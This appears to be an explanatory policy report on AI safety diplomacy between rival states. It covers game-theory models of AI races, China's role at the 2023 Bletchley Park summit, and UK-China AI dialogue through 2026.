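# International AI cooperation across political alliances and with autocracies

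## What cooperation across alliances means and why rivals attempt it

Since 2023, governments whose armed forces plan for war against each other have tried to agree on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, that armies could lose track of what their automated systems are doing, and that a very capable system could escape its makers' control. Britain began this diplomacy in November 2023, when it invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Further summits, United Nations meetings and talks between the United States and China followed.

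### Who leads, and who stands with whom

Two countries dominate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese organisations 30 and South Korean ones 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain released one each. The American lead in computing power is larger. The first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

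A fivefold lead in hardware has given the United States a fairly short lead in time, though. From 2023 to late 2025, American models always held the top spot in the research group Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Both countries' ambitions also depend on Taiwan, an island that China claims as its own, where a single company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

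The United States has defence treaties with the other members of NATO and with Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand. China has one with North Korea, and a close partnership but no defence treaty with Russia. Some policy proposals treat this as a division between democracies and autocracies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for instance, calls on democracies to form a supply-chain coalition that would open its markets only to AI with verifiable safety.

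Alliances do not follow the line between democracies and autocracies. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain as closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive. All five are long-standing security partners of the United States. The report classes the Philippines, Thailand and Türkiye, a NATO member, as electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections but without enough freedom of speech and association for them to be fair.

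India is hard to place for a different reason. It has no defence treaty with Washington, buys Russian weapons, and belongs with China and Russia to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body. Most people would call it a democracy, but Nord and colleagues call it an electoral autocracy. If an autocracy is instead defined as a state whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections, India is not one, since its voters took away the governing party's majority in 2024. V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of humanity living in the autocracies. A coalition limited to democracies would leave out most of the world's people, several American partners, and Singapore, which hosts an international scientific exchange on AI safety.

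### What counts as cooperation

Scholars have not settled on a definition of cooperation, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use *cooperation* to cover both coordination and collaboration. In *coordination*, states acknowledge a shared view or goal and pursue it separately. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, for example, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent about the design and use of AI, leaving each government to decide whether and how to act on it. In *collaboration*, states do a piece of work jointly. The American and British AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise. The United States and Britain also endorsed the Seoul statement, so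 they have cooperated in both ways.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. By these definitions, this was coordination, because it did not require Americans to work alongside Chinese counterparts.

What talks can achieve depends partly on who takes part. Diplomats call official talks "Track 1" and unofficial ones "Track 2", terms that Joseph Montville of the US State Department coined in 1981. Official talks are meetings between governments, such as the American and Chinese session on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial talks bring together scientists, former officials or companies who have no authority to commit anyone. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issue consensus statements by scientists. The participants' lack of authority makes unofficial talks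 easier to arrange and franker, but it also lets governments ignore the results.

American and Chinese researchers cooperate much more than their governments do on AI. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in the two countries write more papers together than those in any other pair of countries. The two governments first put AI on the agenda of a presidential summit in 2023.

### Why rivals cooperate at all

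Bucknall and colleagues use the history of other strategic technologies to identify four plausible reasons why rivals have worked together. They do not present the list as complete.

Rival states cooperate on some dangers because neither can handle them alone. The United States and China agreed to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency because the criminals operate across borders, where each country's police have limited reach. The equivalent danger in AI is loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in almost every field. It therefore recommends bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by scientists from several regions,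 extends the argument to companies. It says that even competitors gain from sharing work on risk evaluation, risk-management standards and some methods of verifying that another party is keeping an agreement.

A country that is ahead may also want its rival to have a safety measure. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised firing of a nuclear weapon. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything else. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology requires close technical contact and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. AI safety techniques are probably closer to this complex kind, and some also make models more capable.

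Rivals also cooperate to avoid misunderstandings. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory to see what their neighbours' armies were doing. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of a mistake without limiting anyone's weapons. Such measures require less trust than exchanging technology, so they are a natural first step for governments that trust each other little.

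Finally, rivals cooperate to share costs. Russia and the United States built the International Space Station with other partners, and a group of countries that includes several rivals is building the fusion reactor ITER. This seems the weakest of the four motives for cooperating on frontier AI, because the country with three quarters of the hardware has little need for a partner's money, though sharing costs might matter more to a smaller state.

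### Why agreement is hard

A simple game with two states gives the standard explanation of why states race even if everyone gains from caution. Each year, each state chooses either to restrain its AI development for safety or to race. The numbers show how well each state does, with the row state's result first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
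| **State races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two sides play this game, a prisoner's dilemma, once. Racing earns a side 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

States meet again, however, and repetition changes the sums. Let each state count next year's result at a fraction δ of this year's, the year after at δ², and so on. Let both also follow a harsh rule: restrain until the other side breaks the agreement, then race for ever. Game theorists call this rule the grim trigger. A state that keeps the agreement collects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A state that breaks it collects 5 once and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

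3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With δ at 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and a breach 9. With δ at 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and a breach 5.4, so the agreement collapses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that δ can be read as the probability that the game goes on, rather than as patience, with little mathematical difference. On that reading, restraint needs at least an even chance of another round. Perfectly rational players who knew which round was the last would race in it because nothing follows, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the start. Real people in long games mostly cooperate until near the end.

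A high δ makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing is also stable. Which of the two prevails depends on what each side expects of the other. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested whether talking shifts those expectations. They had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against an AI chatbot and the rest against another person. Against the chatbot, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without any conversation and in 84% after one chat before the first round. An earlier experiment between humans, by Dvorak and Fehrler, had found a rise of 53 percentage points. These results give some support to the idea that talks are worthwhile even when they aren't binding, though both experiments used laboratory players with only a few pounds at stake. In the newer study, participants also kept nearly all their promises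 to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish, and the grim trigger depends on such threats being real.

In the game, each side learns at once what the other did, but actual AI training runs happen inside guarded data centres, where cheating can go unseen. If a breach stays hidden for *k* years, the cheater receives a payoff of 5 in each of those years, and the condition for restraint becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.5, where δ is the weight placed on the future. The required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 if cheating stays hidden for two years, and to 0.84 if it stays hidden for four. Verification would lower it again by exposing breaches sooner.

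The other missing feature is a decisive win. If the first state to build a very powerful system gains a permanent advantage, there may be no later rounds in which to punish it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a final prize and a risk of losing everything, which rises with unsafe play. In each round, two reckless players earn 2 each and two careful players earn 1 each, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each, while two reckless players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The two players therefore do better by both being careful only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, and even then each is still tempted to be reckless in every round.

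*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a pause on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In its model, two states choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that strikes both. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the states believe that catastrophe would be. Both pause if they fear it enough, and both race if they fear losing to the rival more. In between, each state would rather pause, provided it can count on the other to do the same. The incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, and under some conditions the leader pauses while the laggard races.

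That last case is a problem of trust, and diplomacy can help most there. Most arguments about talking to China rest on a disagreement over whether Washington and Beijing are in that case or in the plain race. The model cannot settle this because the answer depends on what leaders believe. The paper also concedes that a lack of verification could block a pause that both sides wanted. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

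### Three recurring obstacles

Loyalty to allies is a recurring concern. A government that deals with a rival has to explain itself to its allies, who may have shared secrets with it or made sacrifices for a common policy. Blocs also build their own institutions. Tanner and colleagues report that by the summer of 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supply chains, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) blames export controls (laws that forbid or license the sale of a technology to named countries) and regional blocs for a widening "trust deficit". The paper's language is close to Beijing's and includes the official phrase about a community with a shared future for humankind, but the complaint is also common outside China.

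Distrust of closed governments is harder to argue against. Where no free press, opposition party or independent court can expose a broken promise, foreigners have fewer ways to learn of it, and cooperation in a repeated game breaks down when breaches stay hidden. This concern is perhaps weaker for AI than for armies, because AI companies in open societies are secretive too. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are the least transparent, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withholding details of how they train their most resource-intensive systems. A Chinese official therefore also has reasons for suspicion.

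The third obstacle is issue linkage, making cooperation on one issue depend on concessions on another. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. But governments can choose to keep issues separate. In November 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, days after the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, insisted that competition would not affect the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

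### Measuring how far a case has gone

Announcements tend to make every meeting sound like a breakthrough. Five steps help to tell the cases apart:

1. A meeting held. The governments sat down together, as the Americans and Chinese did in Geneva in 2024, whether or not anything came of it.
2. Words agreed. They endorsed a common text or announced a common position. The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI belongs here. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.
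3. A standing channel. Officials have a regular meeting or an agreed line that they can use without negotiating afresh each time. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set one up for AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said that this "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's new term for all AI, would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A promise to open a channel still counts as words until officials use it.
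4. Joint work. Experts from both sides carry out a task together, such as testing a model.
5. A binding and checked obligation. A state accepts a duty under international law, and others can verify that it complies, as American and Soviet inspectors did under the missile treaty of 1987.

Some planners treat steps like these as a sequence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lays out a staged plan in which secure lines between American officials and their foreign counterparts, information exchanges and prototype verification tools come before a formal treaty. Governments may not follow that order. Scientists can work together for years without any agreement between their leaders, and governments can stop using a communication channel after a week of tension.

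## China at the UK AI Safety Summit, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced in June 2023 that he would host the first major global summit on AI safety. His government officially invited China after weeks of speculation about the guest list. It remained unclear, even after the summit ended, how much of it Chinese officials could join, according to *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

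### A disputed invitation

James Cleverly visited Beijing in August 2023, the first foreign secretary to do so in five years, as Britain tried to repair a badly damaged relationship with China. In September he defended inviting China to the summit, arguing that Britain could not protect its own public from the dangers of AI while shutting out one of the leading AI countries. The invitation fitted a wider policy of guarding British institutions, staying close to allies, and dealing with Beijing where it served the national interest.

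The timing was awkward because the Sunday Times had revealed earlier that month that police had arrested a researcher in Parliament on suspicion of spying for China. The arrest strengthened calls from Conservative MPs for the government to label China a threat to national security. The researcher denied the allegation, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025, before trial.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him in late October asking him to withdraw China's invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that she stressed the need to work with allies instead. Truss also argued that Beijing regards AI as a means of state control, and that no reasonable person would expect it to honour what it signed. But Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, favoured a careful invitation.

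Sunak gave his answer in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He had just published the government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services, and he described the dangers of AI helping people make chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, a loss of human control over AI. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said a serious strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". "At least trying" is a low bar, since it would have justified the invitation even if China had not attended.

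China accepted that same week, which Chen and Goh of Reuters took as another sign that relations were thawing. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Reuters reported that foreign ministry officials and representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were due to travel with him.

### Day one: Wu and Raimondo share a stage

About 150 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners met at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Wu shared the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Fifteen days earlier, her department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chinese foreign ministry had accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

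Raimondo and Wu both spoke politely. Raimondo said nations could compete vigorously but still had to look for global solutions, and Wu called for collaboration against the unintended harms of frontier models (*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, 2023). But Wu also made two sharper points. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reported them in Time magazine, with a commentary by Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

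Wu defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download, run and alter them. Researchers had long treated this as normal, and it also suited China, whose companies could build on models that American companies had paid to train. Some people in the West were moving away from open release because nobody can recall a powerful model once criminals or terrorists have a copy.

Wu also said, with Raimondo listening, that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Drexel heard an allusion to the chip rules, and that seems correct, because a government that withholds the necessary hardware would be infringing that right. The remark was therefore a complaint about Raimondo's department as well as an apparent courtesy to poorer countries.

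China had already made this complaint official policy on 18 October, the day after Washington announced the new chip rules, when it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in its overseas infrastructure programme. China called for AI to remain under human control, for developers to test systems according to how risky they are, and for developing countries to have a bigger say. It proposed discussing a new AI institution within the United Nations. It also insisted that countries have equal rights to develop AI whatever their size, strength or social system, and it opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. These criticisms were clearly aimed at the United States, though China did not name it.

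Wu's delegation came to Bletchley Park partly to promote this document. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* gives this promotion as much prominence as the safety discussions and says the delegation also planned bilateral talks. According to China Daily, Wu asked for an "open, fair, and effective" international framework. In Beijing's usage, openness and fairness include access to technology. Western governments at the summit mostly used "safety" in a narrower sense, so the two sides could agree that AI safety mattered while wanting different things from it.

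### Day two: the meeting in which Britain did not list China

On the second day, Sunak chaired a session for what the British government called a "small group of like-minded senior representatives from governments around the world". Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, attended. Wu did not appear in the group photograph, in any official handshake or at any public event.

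Most of what is publicly known about his whereabouts comes from Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). On Wednesday, Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would hold some sessions together and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". On Thursday, a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day. Sunak did not answer directly, but said he had got the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. A government spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

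On the Friday, the Chinese science ministry said Wu had attended the ministerial meeting after all. When reporters asked why he had not appeared in public, the ministry referred them to the British. It would not explain why China had stayed out of the agreement on testing AI models reached on the day of the meeting.

Britain neither confirmed nor denied the Chinese account. Reuters listed the explanations in circulation: Britain may have wanted to present a united front, which was difficult with a country that was not backing the testing agreement, and protocol may have played a part, since Wu was junior to the others at the table. Protocol could explain a missing handshake, but it hardly explains why Britain refused to say who was in the room. Dowden's remark makes it more likely that Britain wanted China there but did not want to be seen with it while Sunak's own MPs were complaining about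 the invitation.

Thursday's programme had more than one session, including a round table that Dowden chaired, and the ministry did not say how much of the day Wu attended. Neither government has said whether Britain ever offered China the testing text. China may have refused it, or Britain may have designed it for others from the start. A Chinese refusal would suggest that Beijing did not want outsiders near its models, but a British decision not to ask would be no evidence of what Beijing wanted.

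### The text of the Bletchley Declaration

All 28 countries at the summit, along with the European Union, endorsed a joint statement on the first day. The British government published it, with the list of participants, as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Besides the United States and China, the list includes India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Ukraine, Kenya and Brazil, but not Russia. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

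The Bletchley Declaration lists familiar problems such as bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content, then turns to "frontier" AI, which it defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, together with narrower systems that could do similar harm. It warns that people could deliberately misuse these models, or that the models could behave in ways their makers did not intend and could not control. It attributes these risks partly to capabilities that nobody fully understands or can easily predict. It highlights especially the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and from systems that amplify disinformation, and says the most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not.

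That is a fairly strong description of the danger for a text endorsed by both the United States and China, but the commitments are much weaker. The countries' agenda was to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and write "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each government would make its own. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, continue a global dialogue, and meet again in 2024. They said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

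The Declaration is qualified throughout. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, and the signatories twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China and the United States could therefore both sign without changing any regulation. In the terms used earlier, the Declaration is coordination, with a promise of some collaboration on science.

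The Declaration sets no capability limit beyond which a company must stop and no deadline except the next meeting. It creates no inspectors, no penalties and no body to receive complaints. A government that ignored it would break no international law, and other governments would struggle to say what it had done wrong. The Declaration does not mention military AI. In its own Initiative, China asked major powers to be prudent with military AI, though it gave no details. The UK government's record of the discussions, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), mentions the military use of AI as a further risk but adds that it was not the main subject on either day. The Declaration also does not mention Wu's two grievances, open release and access to chips. According to the Chair's Summary, participants debated open models and found arguments on both sides.

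The signatories also welcomed efforts to "protect human rights and fundamental freedoms", but the Declaration provides no way to challenge a signatory over its record on them. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford University, told Time that China was doing cutting-edge work on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, "somewhat counter to the values that they sign up to".

### What China joined and what it did not

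The summit produced three agreements, which press coverage often ran together.

| Agreement | Date | China's part | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | Endorsed it with every other country present | To study shared risks, write their own policies and meet again |
| "State of the Science" report | 2 November | Supported it with every other country present | To nominate experts who would advise the writers |
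| Statement on safety testing | 2 November | Not among the participants | To build up state testing of new models and work on shared methods |

The report, written under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was a scientific review of what frontier AI can do and how it might go wrong. It was adopted on Thursday, 2 November. Accounts of China's involvement that day conflict, possibly because China joined in adopting the report but not in the testing plan.

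Ten countries and the European Union backed the plan in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries were the G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The United States has defence treaties with all the others except Singapore. "Like-minded" did not simply mean "democratic", since the V-Dem Institute classifies Singapore as an autocracy. Ten companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral, but Alibaba and Tencent did not.

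These governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models for dangers to national security and society, both before and after release. Until then, companies had assessed the safety of their own models, which Sunak often described as marking their own homework. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Governments planned to exchange staff, develop shared methods and, if they could do so safely, pass results to other countries where a model would be in use. The plan to share results would have been of little use to China in any case, because companies such as OpenAI did not offer their models there.

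Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the testing statement a "landmark agreement", but governments only "plan" to do most of what is in it, and some of that only "depending on their circumstances". It is still much more concrete than the Declaration. The British government attributed the testing statement's limited membership to an "existing close partnership" between the participants, and the statement refers to cooperation between governments with "aligned interests". Eighteen of the 28 countries at the summit were outside the group, including the Netherlands, Israel, India and Ukraine. China's absence from the list is therefore weaker evidence of a deliberate snub than it first appears, and weaker than the missing photograph.

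### The arguments over inviting China

People who supported the invitation relied on four premises, though they seldom set them out separately.

1. The worst risks of frontier AI cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone.
2. China is one of the few countries that can build such systems, or soon will be.
3. An agreement without such a country would leave much of the danger in place.
4. China is more likely to help reduce the danger if it has a seat than if Britain shuts it out.

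Hardly anyone disputed that the risks cross borders, and the signatories of the Declaration said so outright. China's importance was more debatable in 2023. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, called China and the United States the two major players in developing some frontier models. Yet he also told Time that ChatGPT sometimes beat Baidu's Ernie Bot, the leading Chinese chatbot, even on prompts in Chinese. It was fair to argue then that nobody needed China's agreement yet. That argument is weaker now, because Epoch AI's figures show that Chinese models have since trailed American ones by months rather than years.

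The claim that an agreement needs China is plausible. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat at the table*, argued that such problems cannot be solved without Chinese support. But that argument concerns effective agreements, and Britain was offering a statement of concern. The main dispute was over whether a seat would make China more helpful. That depended on what Beijing wanted, and there is little evidence about this. A week before the summit, Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, and other Chinese academics had joined Western colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel found this striking, since Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and suspected that the academics had cleared it with officials first. If so, Beijing may have been worried about AI, or it may have found talking about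 safety useful in other ways.

Opponents made several arguments that need to be judged separately. Truss argued that Beijing uses AI to control its own people and does not respect international commitments, so its signature would be worthless and Britain would lend it respectability for nothing. Huang's remarks about surveillance support part of this. But the Declaration required so little of China that it had hardly any commitments to break, which also limits what supporters can claim. Sunak said after the summit that some had told him not to invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". The agreement proved the second group wrong, but it could not refute Truss's argument about whether China keeps its commitments.

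Other MPs worried about security and asked why Britain would include a technological rival and military threat in meetings about sensitive technology. That concern applies only if the meetings revealed sensitive information. The first day's discussions were broad, and participants knew that a Chinese delegation was there. Britain limited the more sensitive work on testing to a smaller group. This arrangement largely answers the security objection, though it caused some awkwardness over a photograph.

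A subtler objection is that safety talks could slow China's competitors while Chinese companies catch up, which Drexel raised as one possible motive for China's participation. But no competitor slowed down. The United States had tightened its chip rules two weeks before the summit and did not relax them in response to Wu's attendance.

The last alternative was to work through allies, as the G7 had done in publishing a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October. An allied group can move faster and share more, but it cannot do much about models built elsewhere. Britain was able to do both, inviting China to the first day of the summit and gathering its allies on the second.

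### Trager, Drexel and the treaty on nuclear weapons

Time asked Drexel and Robert Trager whether the United States and China could work together on AI while their wider relationship was getting worse. Trager co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University.

Trager thought rival governments could cooperate on AI. He pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Their relations were not good, but their common interest in keeping the bomb away from other countries was enough for them to agree. Likewise, two governments that share an interest in preventing an AI disaster need not settle their other disputes first.

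Drexel disputed that shared interests would lead to cooperation. He said American diplomats had repeatedly tried to separate common problems, such as climate, space debris and biological risks, from the general rivalry. In their experience, China "chronically subordinates" such problems to its manoeuvring against the United States. He added that the United States was waging "something close to economic war" on China over AI, and that anyone who saw the summit as a sign that the two countries were coming together was overlooking the broader relationship.

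There is evidence for both. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which is the kind of behaviour Drexel had in mind. But the talks resumed, and the two governments issued a joint climate statement less than two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Drexel also said that he was reporting an American perception. A Chinese diplomat might answer that it was Washington that had mixed AI safety with geopolitics, by restricting chip exports and then asking for cooperation.

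The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union. Those two kept their weapons, accepted only a vague duty to negotiate disarmament, and gained by having fewer nuclear powers to worry about. The treaty is a good model for an agreement to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists or criminals, since the United States and China would likewise be restraining others. It is much less useful for judging whether they would restrain themselves, which seems necessary to address the fear of losing control of frontier AI. China joined only in 1992, so the treaty's early record is little evidence of how China behaves.

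Trager and Drexel disagreed less about the effect of American export controls than this quarrel suggests. Drexel thought China might become more cooperative if its leaders decided that the controls had made it impossible to keep up. They would then have a reason to want strict international rules, because the rules would hold back American companies too. Trager doubted that the controls would be enough to govern AI in the long run, so he wanted "multiple irons in the fire", with summits alongside the G7 and direct talks between the United States and China. Their remaining disagreement is over whether narrow cooperation can survive a bad year in the wider relationship, which a two-day summit could not test.

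### How far the summit got

On the five-step scale, Bletchley Park clearly reached the second step. The governments met, which had not been certain a week earlier, and agreed on a text. Cuéllar (2023), who then led the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, called this a "major diplomatic breakthrough" while granting that Britain had not come close to solving every policy problem. That is fair if the summit is compared with what came before, because the United States and China had never endorsed the same description of catastrophic risk from AI in an earlier statement by governments.

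The third step, a standing channel, is more doubtful. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, which would give officials more occasions to meet, but each host would draw up its own guest list and agenda. The summit also gave American and Chinese officials no emergency line to each other. The scientific report was a start on the fourth step, joint work, and went further than anything else China agreed to there. The summit produced nothing close to the fifth step, a binding and verified obligation. Participants discussed stricter ideas, such as treating a powerful model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or testing models during training. According to the Chair's Summary, they left these for later summits.

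Restraint in the game described earlier depends on expectations and on detecting breaches. The Declaration may have slightly changed expectations by showing that officials from both governments would say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. It did not help anyone detect a breach, because it did not define what would count as one.

### Britain and China on AI after 2023

The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 wanted better relations with Beijing. When David Lammy, its first foreign secretary, visited in October 2024, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged him to raise AI safety as one of the few areas where the two countries could cooperate.

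British and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office chaired it, and officials from four other Chinese agencies and several British departments attended. The two sides agreed to keep in touch on global AI governance, carry out the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 United Nations agreement on digital technology), and help developing countries build up their abilities. The Chinese account mentions "safe" development but does not mention frontier models, testing or accidents, the subjects Britain had invited China to discuss in 2023.

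*China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports another such meeting on 20 May 2026, exactly a year later, with the same chairmen and agencies and much the same outcome. The article gives Jones a new job title, which suggests that a second meeting did take place, but the details are so similar that it may be the 2025 statement under a new date. Whether there was a second meeting matters because a yearly dialogue, unlike a single meeting, would begin to count as a standing channel.

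Keir Starmer, who succeeded Sunak, said in December 2025 that China was a threat to British security but that Britain should still cooperate with it where it could. According to RUSI, the possible subjects he named included the use of AI in weapons systems, which the Bletchley Declaration had left out. Starmer went to Beijing the following month. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, Xi Jinping urged wider cooperation in AI, education, finance and low-carbon technology. Xi treated AI as one of several business opportunities. The UK government's summary of Starmer's talks with the premier, *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026), covers trade, services, security and climate change but does not mention AI.

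When Yvette Cooper, by then foreign secretary, visited Beijing in June 2026, the Chinese government (2026) reported that she was willing to deepen cooperation on AI, trade, energy and other matters. Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK's Cooper in Beijing defends warming relations towards China* that Cooper spoke of discussing "the challenges of the future of AI" before flying on to Shenzhen, a centre of the Chinese technology industry. In a September phone call with Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, Xi called both countries major technology powers and proposed working together on technology. In return, Burnham raised domestic security, Ukraine, Hong Kong, human rights and consular cases, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences*.

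The most direct British call for cooperation since Bletchley Park came on 5 December 2026, when Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a conference in Doha that the Chinese government had "a valuable voice" on AI and that the West had to talk to it. Wickham, in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*, reports that she thought the two sides could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and evaluation, and a shared understanding that humans must stay in control. She expected AI systems to begin improving themselves soon and warned of a period of broad cyber disruption. *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) adds that she wanted developers to let others test their products before release, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do.

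In 2023, Sunak's critics cited China's spying as a reason to exclude it from talks on AI. Three years later, the head of the service that spies on China called for such talks. The topics she listed included testing, the only subject that ten governments had settled at Bletchley Park without China.

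## The summits after Bletchley Park and Britain's plan for the 2027 G20

The governments at Bletchley Park promised to meet again, and have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States and China have each endorsed three of the four main summit texts, but they endorsed the same text only twice, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. The two governments wanted to turn the general concerns of 2023 into specific tasks, and they added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda.

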